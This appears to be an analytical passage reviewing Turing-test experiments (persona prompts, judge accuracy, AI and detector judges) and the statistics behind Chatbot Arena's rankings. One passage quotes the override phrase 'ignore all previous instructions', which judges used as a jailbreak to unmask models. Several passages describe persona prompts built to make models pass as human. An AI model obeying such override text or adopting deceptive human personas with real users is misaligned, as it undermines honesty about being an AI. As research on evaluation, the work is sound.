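An earlier experiment suggests that a persona can matter more than the choice of model. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a two-party test with 500 people from Prolific. They gave GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 the same persona, a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, made spelling mistakes and did not take the game seriously. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of games and GPT-3.5 in 50 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the later three-party test, GPT-4.5 without a persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges.

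Temtsin and colleagues compare the persona from the two-party test with Eugene Goostman's. The two-party persona prompt told the model to admit that it did not know much and was bad at maths, which may have made judges more forgiving. Jones and Bergen respond to the general charge that the models rely on cheap tricks. They argue that a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than a real person, not just plausible, and conclude that tricks of grammar and vocabulary can make a model fail but are not enough on their own to make it succeed.

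That is probably right about a program as limited as ELIZA, which would soon fail to follow the conversation however much slang it used. It is less convincing when both parties can hold a conversation. If judges associate slang with people and tidy prose with chatbots, a fluent machine that uses slang can beat a person who writes tidy prose. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the hidden humans might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

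In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A later Finnish experiment, described in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), gives some reason to doubt the second part of that claim. Researchers gave a model the same account of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own role prompt. They used that prompt in all 36 games and report that the model passed. But they added one instruction, to keep each answer about as long as the human's, which removed a clue that judges in other experiments had used to spot GPT-4. The sample was also small enough that a model that won half of the games could have a long-run win rate anywhere from about 34 to 66 per cent.

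### A pass that depends on the number of games

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if ELIZA's win rate was significantly below 50 per cent and the model's was not. By this rule, both models passed in both groups with the persona.

The rule makes passing easier in a small study. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42 per cent of 76 games against online workers, which was not significantly below half. The same share of 147 games, the number it played with the persona, would have been significantly below half. LLaMa's pass with students is also uncertain, since 49 wins in 108 games are compatible with a long-run win rate as low as 36 per cent.

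GPT-4.5's result with the persona does not have this weakness, because its win rate was significantly above 50 per cent with both groups. Jones and Bergen point out that judges compare each party with their own idea of how humans and AI behave. A machine can therefore beat a real person at seeming human by fitting the judges' idea of a human better. They add that the results could change quickly as people's expectations of AI change.

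### Students and online workers

LLaMa with the persona won 45 per cent of its games against students and 65 per cent against online workers. If the two groups had been equally easy to fool, chance would produce a gap this large only about twice in a thousand studies. The student study alone would suggest that LLaMa was about as convincing as a person, and the online study alone that it was more convincing.

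The students did better than the online workers against all six machines. Overall, the students picked the human in 61 per cent of games and the online workers in 47 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The prompts differed a little between the studies. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* reprints the persona prompt and notes only one changed word, the name of the recruitment system. Jones and Bergen also gave the models background that the human players in each study would share, such as the pay on Prolific or the current timetable of psychology classes. This background was meant to make the models more convincing, so it is unlikely to explain why they did worse with students.

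Jones and Bergen suggest that shared campus knowledge helped the students. A student can ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch, and another student will know the answer. The Prolific workers had less in common with each other. They were 39 years old on average, compared with 21 for the students, and probably lived in many different places.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Students asked more questions about logic and maths, while online workers asked more about emotions and more often tried to get the other party to say something taboo. But students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies, so their choice of questions does not seem to be the main reason for their higher accuracy. If campus knowledge were the whole explanation, their advantage should have been concentrated in conversations about the campus, although a hidden student might have mentioned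 campus life unprompted.

The persona's age cannot explain the gap between the groups, because the gap for LLaMa was just as large without the persona. Age could still have mattered, since a 19-year-old character sounds much like a real undergraduate but stands out beside a 39-year-old.

The students may have scored higher than the online workers without being better judges. Each group supplied its own hidden humans, and the students may have been easier to recognise as people. Jones and Bergen could have tested this by having students judge games with online workers as the hidden humans, and online workers judge games with students. New judges could also read the existing conversations, as language models do in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), though these judges could not ask their own questions.

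The students chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student in 69 per cent of games, so whatever helped them was not enough against it.

### What the judges knew and what they asked

After the last round, participants answered questions about themselves. Age, knowledge of how language models work and frequency of chatbot use did not consistently predict accuracy across the two groups. Among online workers, accuracy varied with gender, the number of games completed and how intelligent they thought AI was, but none of these mattered among students. Students who thought they had done well usually had, while online workers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

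This is weak evidence that expertise makes no difference. Participants rated their own knowledge, and few of the psychology students and Prolific workers were probably specialists. Each person also judged only four games, against machines that varied widely in how hard they were to identify. Someone guessing at random would get at least three of the four right about 31 per cent of the time, so individual scores are too noisy to reveal a modest benefit from knowledge. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology to see whether anyone can reliably tell the machines from the humans.

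Jones and Bergen's earlier tests gave conflicting answers about whether knowing more about language models makes people more accurate. In the public online test reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, people who knew more about language models and had played more games were more accurate. In their 2024 test on Prolific, knowledge made no difference. People who choose to play such a game may differ from people paid to play it, and more of them may know the subject well.

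Most of the judges' questions differed from the kind that Floridi and his students had recommended at Reading. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They asked directly whether the other party was human in 19 per cent, and asked about its surroundings or the game's interface in 13 per cent. Only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. A game could count in more than one category.

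Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). Few judges did either. Those who did may have been better at the game anyway, so the figures do not prove that the tactics worked. The Boston organisers banned this sort of trick in 1991 to protect the programs.

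Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful, but in the 2024 test, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen think such questions are easy for models because their training text is full of people describing love or the wind on their faces. The change may also reflect the newer models or the different format.

Of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, 27 per cent concerned style, such as a typing error, and 23 per cent concerned how the conversation flowed. Many judges said they just had a feeling. The reasons that most often accompanied correct verdicts concerned how a party handled questions ("always asks question back") and what it did not know. Eugene Goostman had relied on answering questions with questions, which these judges seem to have found suspicious.

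Some judges picked the human because that person didn't know something they thought any AI would know. The same reasoning failed in 1991, when judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human, for a program because she knew so much, even though programs then knew almost nothing. It works better now that chatbots know far more than any one person, unless the model's persona includes instructions to pretend to know less.

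### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen then recruited 205 more people from Prolific for 396 games that lasted 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The typical conversation had 22 messages, up from eight.

GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Both language models passed under the researchers' rule, and GPT-5's margin above 50 per cent was of borderline statistical significance. Again, neither knowledge of language models nor use of chatbots predicted who judged well.

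LLaMa and ELIZA give better evidence of what the extra time did than GPT-5 does, since both had also played five-minute games against Prolific workers. GPT-5's score can't isolate the effect of time, because GPT-4.5 might have scored differently from GPT-5 in a game of any length. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent and ELIZA's from 27 to 17 per cent. Chance alone would produce each drop about one time in ten, but both are in the direction one would expect if judges do better with more time. An improvement of about ten points would be useful to judges, but they still chose LLaMa more often than the real person.

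### Why judges caught older models nine times out of ten

Judges in two other three-party tests had far less trouble identifying the machine than those in San Diego. In the test by Temtsin and colleagues, judges gave 36 correct verdicts out of 37 on GPT-4-Turbo. In a test Restrepo Echavarría published in 2025, they identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten.

Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes Restrepo Echavarría's claim that nobody had previously run even a minimally serious test of this kind, and his conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails. Restrepo Echavarría's test consisted of ten games on WhatsApp, with a seven-minute limit and a single prompt. The judges were right in nine. He put the chance of such a result at less than 1 per cent, which is the probability of exactly nine correct verdicts if judges guess, not the probability that ChatGPT-4 would pass a test. The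 result makes pure guessing unlikely, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 60 to 98 per cent.

Giunti also distinguishes an absolute standard, such as judges being right half the time, from a relative one, based on how close the machine's score comes to that of real people. The choice can change the result of a two-party test. In 2024, GPT-4 met the absolute standard when judges called it human 54 per cent of the time, but it fell short of the relative one because they called the real people human 67 per cent of the time. In a three-party test with a forced choice, the human wins whenever the machine loses, so a machine that wins half its games meets both standards.

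The judges in Restrepo Echavarría's test said they had recognised ChatGPT-4 because it answered more intelligently than the human. A persona that plays down the model's knowledge would remove this clue.

Temtsin and colleagues prompted GPT-4-Turbo to play a student at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, where their test took place. They told it to write formally, use no more than two sentences, and rarely ask questions back. They also told it to make frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd combination with formal language. The judges came from the same campus, and the prompt included no local information such as a timetable, so the judges may have had the same advantage as the San Diego students.

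The San Diego results help show how much of the gap the prompt might explain. The table compares games with judges of about the same age.

| | GPT-4.5 with persona, San Diego students | GPT-4o without persona, San Diego students | GPT-4-Turbo, Temtsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of participants | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Time | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | No limit, 14 minutes on average |
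| Style the prompt asked for | Slang | None in particular | Formal, with errors |
| Judge identified the human | 31% (33 of 107) | 83% (45 of 54) | 97% (36 of 37) |

Most of the gap between 31 and 97 per cent is between the first two columns, which had the same judges and time limit but differed in persona and model. The model alone probably does not explain it, since San Diego students also identified the human in 72 per cent of their games against GPT-4.5 without the persona. GPT-4o could also be convincing with a persona. In a two-party test reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), undergraduates called it human 77 per cent of the time.

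Chance would produce the remaining gap, between 83 and 97 per cent, about one time in 20. Temtsin and colleagues suspect the five-minute limit, arguing that time pressure makes people use simpler strategies and that a machine can use up the time with long answers. In their data, the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. But judges made only one mistake about GPT-4-Turbo, so there were almost no errors for game length to predict, and judges who found a game difficult may have taken longer over it.

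Preparation may explain the 97 per cent. Temtsin and colleagues had their judges practise with a dummy chatbot, rehearse the decision and play a single game in a quiet room, while the San Diego participants played eight rounds online. Expertise is a less likely explanation, because Temtsin and colleagues excluded anyone from computer science or philosophy. Testing the slang-using persona in the New Zealand set-up would show whether practised judges with unlimited time can identify it as a machine.

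## Whether the machine imitates well or the judge judges badly

When judges cannot tell a machine from a person, the imitation may be excellent, or the judges may be missing clues that a better judge would use. Their scores can be the same in both cases. Zhao and colleagues set out to separate a failure of encoding, in which the text holds no trace of its source, from a failure of readout, in which the judge misses or misreads the trace.

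Giving the same text to a different judge helps show whether the machine imitated well or the first judge judged badly. If any judge, whether a person, a language model or a statistical formula, can tell that a machine wrote the text, the text must contain some trace of its origin. It is hard to prove that a text has no such trace, because a more capable judge may later find one that every earlier judge missed.

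### 3,824 people and one pair of answers each

The text came from the Strange Stories, a psychological test in which people read a short story, for example about a lie or an ironic remark, and explain what a character meant. Zhao and colleagues paired people's answers with answers from GPT-4 or GPT-5. They used only correct answers, so that mistakes about the story could not reveal the source.

The researchers recruited 3,824 people on Prolific. Each person read one story and one pair of answers. The researchers told them that one answer came from a human and the other from an AI. Half had to pick out the AI's answer and half the human's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 did the same task, each on the pairs that contained answers from its own model generation.

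| Machine answers | Judge | d′ when looking for the AI | d′ when looking for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

With GPT-5's answers, people were right about 65 per cent of the time when looking for the AI and about 55 per cent when looking for the human. As a judge, GPT-5 was right about 90 per cent of the time on either question. Its d′ was close to the maximum of about 2.6, the score for a judge who never made a mistake. The maximum was that low because the researchers calculated d′ from only eight verdicts per pair and adjusted for the small number.

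Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, a formula that weighs 12 features of the two answers, including length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3 per cent accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent. GPT-5 wrote more like a person than GPT-4 did, so encoding had weakened a little. But people's accuracy fell by more than ten points on either question, while the classifier's fell by about six, so most of people's difficulty with GPT-5 was a failure of readout.

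But the comparison puts the people at a disadvantage. The classifier was trained on pairs whose sources were labelled, whereas each person judged a single pair with no practice. Some might have done much better after fifty pairs with feedback. The GPT models were also answering questions about stories without being told to pass as human, so the 92.5 per cent does not show how detectable their answers would be if they had been told to.

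### Looking for the AI or for the human

Every pair contained one human answer and one AI answer, so anyone who knows which is the AI's also knows which is the human's. The answers were the same whichever question the judges got, so the gap between 0.77 and 0.27 must come from how people read the answers. Perhaps people have a clearer idea of how a chatbot writes than of how a person does.

GPT-4 is an extreme example of this effect. As a judge, it tended to pick the longer answer whether it was looking for the AI or the human. Its own answers were usually longer, so this tendency helped it find the AI but made it worse than chance at finding the human.

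The wording of the question could decide whether a machine passes. Suppose a contest collects 147 verdicts, the number behind GPT-4.5's result with online workers in San Diego, and fails a machine only if judges identify it significantly more often than chance. If the judges are right 65 per cent of the time, the machine will fail about 19 such contests out of 20. If they are right 55 per cent of the time, it will fail only about one in four. On these figures, GPT-5 would usually fail if the organisers asked which answer was the AI's and usually pass if they asked which was the human's. The San Diego judges had to pick the human.

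### Clues that had gone out of date

Length was an excellent clue to GPT-4, and judges used it correctly. GPT-5's answers were no longer noticeably longer than people's, but judges still treated length as a sign of AI. They made little use of dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors, which now distinguished the model's answers from people's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that judges had learned what older models sounded like and had not adjusted to the newer one.

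Their data on chatbot use partly support this. People who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better than others at finding GPT-5's answer, and they relied on punctuation and typing errors instead of length. But they were no better at finding the human's answer, and frequent use made no difference with GPT-4's answers. Knowing how GPT-5 punctuates should help someone find either answer, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation.

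People who were more familiar with AI were also more accurate when judging speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, played recorded conversations to 397 people, who said whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. Those most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time and those least familiar 64.2 per cent. Younger people also did better, so age may account for some of this gap. Machines were much easier to detect in speech than in text, and listeners called the nine systems human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time. The systems were weak in rhythm, intonation and emotional expression, but their logic and memory were close to human level.

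Judges' explanations do not reliably show which clues they used. Zhao and colleagues compared the features judges mentioned with those that predicted their choices. When people tried to identify GPT-5's answer, the two matched no better than chance. When GPT-5 was the judge, its explanations included many of the predictive features but reversed the effect of some. For example, they listed greater detail as a sign of AI, but GPT-5 tended to choose the more detailed answer as the human's. The reasons judges type after a Turing test, which several of the San Diego studies sorted into categories, may be similarly unreliable.

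### Colloquial Finnish

A test in Finland shows how a misleading clue can produce a result that looks like guessing. *Cultural Competence in Context* predicted that Finnish judges would catch ChatGPT 5.2, because models have seen much less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In each of 36 games, the judge put at least three questions to a person and to the model, and said after each pair of answers which one came from the human. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

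The researchers scored the judges with an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + undecided)

A judge who is always right has a ratio of 1, one who is always wrong has −1, and one who guesses has about 0. A verdict counted as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest confidence rating. At the end of the games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, for a ratio of 0.03. The 178 verdicts given during the games had a ratio of −0.02.

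These judges relied on cues rather than simply guessing. In 23 of the 178 verdicts, they said they had chosen an answer because it was colloquial. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. One judge picked an answer for its missing comma and a spoken verb form, and gave no weight to the other party's advice to their ten-year-old self, which was to buy Bitcoin at 18.

Colloquial language did distinguish the two parties, but the model was usually the one using it. A judge who had treated it as a sign of the machine would have been right in 15 of the 17 decided cases. The judges misread a useful cue, and the prompt encouraged this mistake by telling the model to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences. Without those 23 verdicts, the judges were right slightly more often than wrong, 64 times to 55.

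Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes (a ratio of 0.14), or relied on what they knew about language models (0.29). When they went by language of any kind, the ratio was −0.35. The two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39 per cent of the verdicts, so the differences between these categories are approximate. The count for colloquial language is more reliable because it includes only judges who named it.

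### Fluency and competence

The Finnish researchers took their method from the sociologist Harry Collins, who uses imitation games to study people. *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017) describes games in which someone from one social group pretends to belong to another, and a real member of that other group judges. The paper reports a pass rate, which is 1 minus the identification ratio. If judges do no better than guessing, the pass rate is 100 per cent, while the win rate is 50 per cent when no judge is undecided, so the two rates are not comparable.

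Blind people pretending to be sighted had a pass rate of 86 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for sighted people pretending to be blind. Collins and colleagues explain that blind people have heard sighted people talk all their lives, but sighted people rarely hear blind people talk among themselves. Collins calls the ability to talk like a member of a group without sharing its practices "interactional expertise". In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) treat the Turing test as another measure of this expertise, showing how well a person or a computer can fit into a way of life.

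On this view, a pass depends on the imitator's fluency and on how well the judge knows what sets real members apart. Collins tested his own fluency after years of studying gravitational-wave physicists. Nine physicists compared his answers to technical questions with a real physicist's. Seven could not tell who was who, and two thought Collins was the physicist. But the rules excluded mathematical questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove stylistic clues, so the judges could go only by what the answers said. In the tests of language models, judges relied largely on style, which often misled them.

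When a game includes a machine, as in the Finnish study, the judge must know what machines can do as well as what people do. In earlier games between human players, language had been the most reliable way to catch an impostor. The Finnish judges knew colloquial Finnish well, but they wrongly assumed that a machine could not write it.

### Asking questions and reading answers

PARRY's judges had only transcripts to read, and their verdicts were close to chance. Judges in a live test can choose their own questions, but *Judging the Judges* (2025) found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between live judges and people who only read the transcripts. Rathi, Bergen and Jones ran 616 two-party tests with undergraduates, then had 50 other students from the same pool read transcripts of the conversations. The live judges were right 64 per cent of the time and the readers 60 per cent.

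The study cannot rule out a useful advantage for live judges. A rough calculation from the published test statistic gives a range from about 5 points in the readers' favour to 13 points in the live judges' favour. An earlier version of the experiment found a gap of 16 points, but its live judges came from social media and its readers were students, so the two groups may have differed in ability.

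Readers also benefit from any good questions the live judge asked. In games about gender at the University of Granada, Collins and colleagues had either individuals or groups of four write the questions, and later showed the answers to new judges. Pass rates were about half as high when a group had written the questions. If the San Diego students had asked better questions, both they and their readers might have caught more machines. Rathi and colleagues also suggest that judges may not have known which questions would be most revealing.

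Readers called GPT-4o human 84 per cent of the time when it had a persona that used informal language and made spelling mistakes, compared with 73 per cent for real people. When the prompt only told GPT-4o to persuade the judge, they called it human 30 per cent of the time. The readers identified ELIZA in 88 per cent of its conversations, so they were paying attention. As in the later three-party games, they seem to have noticed a difference between the persona and real people, and taken it for a sign of humanity. How much they said they knew about language models had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

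### Why studies of AI judges disagree

A language model can take the judge's place, as in the inverted Turing test that the psychologist Stuart Watt proposed in 1996. Models' results as judges range from worse than guessing to far better than people. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 transcripts of 500 two-party tests, and the 2025 study gave GPT-4o the same 616 conversations that the students had judged. *Inverse Turing Bench* uses 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego games and asks the judge to pick the one with two humans. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) placed 17 people and 19 chatbots in group chats of four. After three minutes, each person and chatbot had to say which of the others were human.

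| Test | AI judge | AI judge right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 36% | 65% live, 49% reading |
| Rathi and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 49% | 64% live, 60% reading |
| Turing Hotel | Four small open models | 47% | 72% |
| *Inverse Turing Bench* | GPT-4 | 48% | 55% live |
| *Inverse Turing Bench* | GPT-5.5 | 76% | 55% live |
| *Inverse Turing Bench* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 55% live |
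| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5 | About 90% | About 55% to 65% |

Much of the disagreement about how well AI models judge comes from the models' age and size. The studies that found AI judges to be poor used older or smaller models. On the same pairs of conversations, GPT-3.5 was right 40 per cent of the time, GPT-4 48 per cent and GPT-5.5 76 per cent.

The form of the verdict also matters. Rathi and colleagues concluded in 2025 that GPT-4o was less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines, but their figures suggest otherwise.

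| Judge, 2025 study | Humans called human | Machines called human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who asked the questions | 71% | 40% | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| Students who read the transcripts | 73% | 47% | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 75% | 0.73 | −1.04 |

GPT-4o's d′ was about the same as the students'. Its accuracy was low because it called 81 per cent of the parties human when 64 per cent of them were machines. Pooling students who use different criteria lowers their combined d′ somewhat, so a typical student may have been more sensitive than the table suggests. Even so, GPT-4o differed from the students mainly in its strong bias towards answering "human", which a forced choice between two parties would have removed.

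GPT-4 had a different problem in the 2024 study. It judged real people to be human only 35 per cent of the time and machines to be human about 62 per cent of the time, which gives a d′ of about −0.7. It must have detected some difference between them, but it usually gave the wrong verdict, as it did when Zhao and colleagues asked it to find the human's answer. When the researchers showed GPT-4 fifty transcripts in a row, without telling it whether it was right, its accuracy rose to 58 per cent. The sample was small, but the rise suggests GPT-4 judged better when it could compare several conversations.

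In the Turing Hotel, the chatbots wrote messages more than three times as long as people's and made about half as many spelling mistakes. The AI judges missed these clues and called too many parties human. The human judges' score of 72 per cent may be less impressive than it looks. Di Maio and colleagues write that an answer was correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else, but their other figures fit better if 72 per cent is the share of individual parties that people labelled correctly. In that case, about 28 per cent of the parties were human, and a judge who called everyone a machine would also have scored about 72 per cent.

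Personas also affect AI judges. On the San Diego pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96 per cent of the time when the machine had no persona and 59 per cent when it had one. The original human judges were right 69 per cent of the time without a persona and 40 per cent with one. A study's result therefore depends on how many of its machines had a persona, and in this one almost half did.

The best AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, came out after the models they were judging, so training on text from those models may have helped them. They might do worse against models of their own generation. GPT-5 did very well on its own generation's answers in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, but those answers were not written to seem human.

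### A trace that the persona did not remove

GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was the most accurate judge of the San Diego conversations. It picked the right conversation in 89 per cent of pairs. It did worst in games with ELIZA, where it was right only 59 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. Against the language models alone, GPTZero was right 93 per cent of the time, and personas made little difference to its accuracy.

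So when GPT-4.5 and LLaMa beat real people in San Diego, the conversations still contained signs that a machine had written part of them. The persona misled the judges, but the text still differed from a person's. GPTZero would fail Watt's inverted test, which requires a machine judge to make the same mistakes as people.

The San Diego judges can't fairly be called careless for missing what GPTZero found, because detectors of this type rely partly on how predictable each word is to a language model, which nobody can calculate in the middle of a chat. A classifier that used only word frequency did no better than chance on the same conversations. The dense punctuation and lack of typing errors in GPT-5's story answers were visible to anyone who knew to look for them, so practice might help judges notice such signs. When a model plays a persona, judges would probably gain more from asking better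 questions than from reading more closely.

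## Chatbot Arena: how anonymous votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published its first ranking in 2023. The project became a company called LMArena in 2025 and took its present name, Arena, in January 2026. It earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. In June 2026, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the site had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million visitors a month.

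The text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November combines 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon. There is no answer key to check these votes against, so the meaning of a 7-point lead depends on who votes and how Arena turns the votes into scores.

### From a prompt to a vote

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that a visitor types their own question or request, and the site shows answers from two models without naming them. The visitor can send follow-up messages to the same pair before picking the better answer, calling a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the names only after the vote, then draws a new pair for the next answer.

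Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes do not affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Hiding the names keeps a voter's opinion of OpenAI or Google out of the vote, unless the voter recognises a model's style.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model must be publicly available and have at least 1,000 votes before it can appear in the ranking, though developers can also test several unreleased versions under code names. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others and reweights the votes so that this does not distort the scores.

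Since May 2026, some votes have come from people who did not ask for a comparison. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site converts 10 per cent of its ordinary one-model chats, already under way, into battles between two randomly chosen models. These chats involve more coding, longer requests and harder problems than the usual battles. Arena warned that adding these votes would shift some scores slightly, although the models had not changed.

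### Turning votes into scores

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that resembles the rating system for chess players. Each AI model has one score, R, and the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger model a 64 per cent chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it a 91 per cent chance. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points, so voters should prefer Carbon about 51 per cent of the time. Carbon leads the model in tenth place by 26 points and should win about 54 per cent of votes against it.

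A computer searches for the scores that would make the recorded votes most likely. If there are only two models and A wins 60 of 100 votes, A's lead is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. With hundreds of models, the best scores are those that make each model's expected wins, added up over all its battles, equal its actual wins. The method can therefore compare two models that have never been paired, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

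The basic formula doesn't account for ties, so Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They also note that adding the same number to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 1,527 has meaning only in relation to the other scores. Arena therefore fixed one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and measured the others from there.

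The formula assumes that all voters share one order of quality and that their disagreements are random noise around it. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that voters will prefer A to C 76 per cent of the time. No set of scores can represent voters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The formula also gives A the same 70-point lead whether 100 voters each choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, or 60 of them always choose A and 40 always choose B.

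### The same answers with different voters

A split among voters matters most when the two groups are different kinds of people. Suppose lay voters prefer model A to model B 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because A's answers are friendlier, while experts notice more of A's mistakes and prefer B 70 per cent of the time. If experts cast a share e of the votes, A's share of all votes is 0.6 − 0.3e, which the formula converts into a lead.

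| Share of votes from experts | Votes for A | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70 points |
| One in ten | 57% | 49 points |
| One in four | 52.5% | 17 points |
| One in three | 50% | 0 |
| One in two | 45% | −35 points |
| All | 30% | −147 points |

Model A goes from clearly ahead to clearly behind, even though the answers haven't changed. As with the two imaginary judges who differed only in how suspicious they were, the result depends on who is judging. But here we can't tell from the votes alone which group is right, or even that there are two groups.

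The table is based on votes, and people may vote as often as they like. If one visitor in ten is an expert, and experts vote three times as often as lay visitors, experts cast a quarter of the votes and A's lead drops from 49 points to 17. A few enthusiastic users can therefore affect a ranking without intending to manipulate it.

Collecting more votes would not solve the problem. With 100,000 votes, one in ten of them from experts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for A's lead would run from about 47 to 51 points. This narrow interval excludes both the 70-point lead that lay voters would give A and the 147-point deficit that experts would give it. The interval measures how much the score would vary if Arena drew more votes from the same mixture of people.

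### Who votes

In its FAQ, Arena describes its voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't give the number in each group. The voters are volunteers, and Arena argued in a June 2025 post that this makes the votes better because unpaid people vote out of real interest. It also said the site attracts specialists whom a company could not easily hire.

This argument has some merit. A nurse who asks about a nursing problem is probably a better judge of the answer than a paid rater with no medical training. But people also ask about things they do not know, and then they may be unable to check the answer. A voter's expertise can therefore vary from prompt to prompt.

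The subjects of the prompts suggest that voters are unlike the general public. In November 2026, Arena's ranking for software and IT services used 3,086,586 votes, a third of the total for text (Arena, 2026). That category counts prompts about such work, so it does not prove that a third of the voters are programmers. Scale Labs, which runs a rival comparison service, Showdown, has more direct information because it takes its users' job titles from their résumés. It can examine, for example, whether accountants and engineers prefer different answers.

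In Chatbot Arena's founding paper, published in 2024, Wei-Lin Chiang, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters. High agreement on the same answers would limit how far the two groups could differ. In the example above, lay voters choose A 60 per cent of the time and experts 30 per cent, so they must disagree about at least 30 per cent of the pairs, and agreement above 70 per cent would rule the example out.

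How reassuring this is depends on which models the raters compared. If both groups prefer a much stronger model 90 per cent of the time, they will agree on 82 per cent of the pairs even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. Such agreement is weak evidence that they would agree about two excellent models whose answers differ mainly in tone or in errors only a specialist would notice. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than today's best, so their mistakes may have been easier for a layperson to spot.

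### Why two votes could change first place

Even if voters agreed on which models were better, it would take many votes to separate today's leaders. Using only direct battles between two models with a true gap of 7 points, Arena would need about 19,000 votes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A model that has just reached the minimum of 1,000 votes would have a margin of error of roughly 22 points either way, assuming evenly matched opponents with well-established scores. A gap of 22 points is about the distance between first and eighth place in November 2026.

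Since November 2025, Arena has shown a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is its best possible rank plus the number of other models whose intervals overlap its own. For example, if every score in the November 2026 ranking had a margin of 5 points, Gemini 4 Carbon's range would be first to second, and Gemini 4 Argon's would be first to fourth.

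Huang and colleagues examined how easily removing a few well-chosen votes can change a ranking. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates all the scores. It can miss cases where a small removal would change the order, but the full recalculation confirms any change it reports.

In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes from when GPT-4 was the leading model, removing two votes (0.003 per cent) was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a far weaker model, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th) in the other. The researchers had GPT-5.1 review the answers, and it flagged both votes as unusual.

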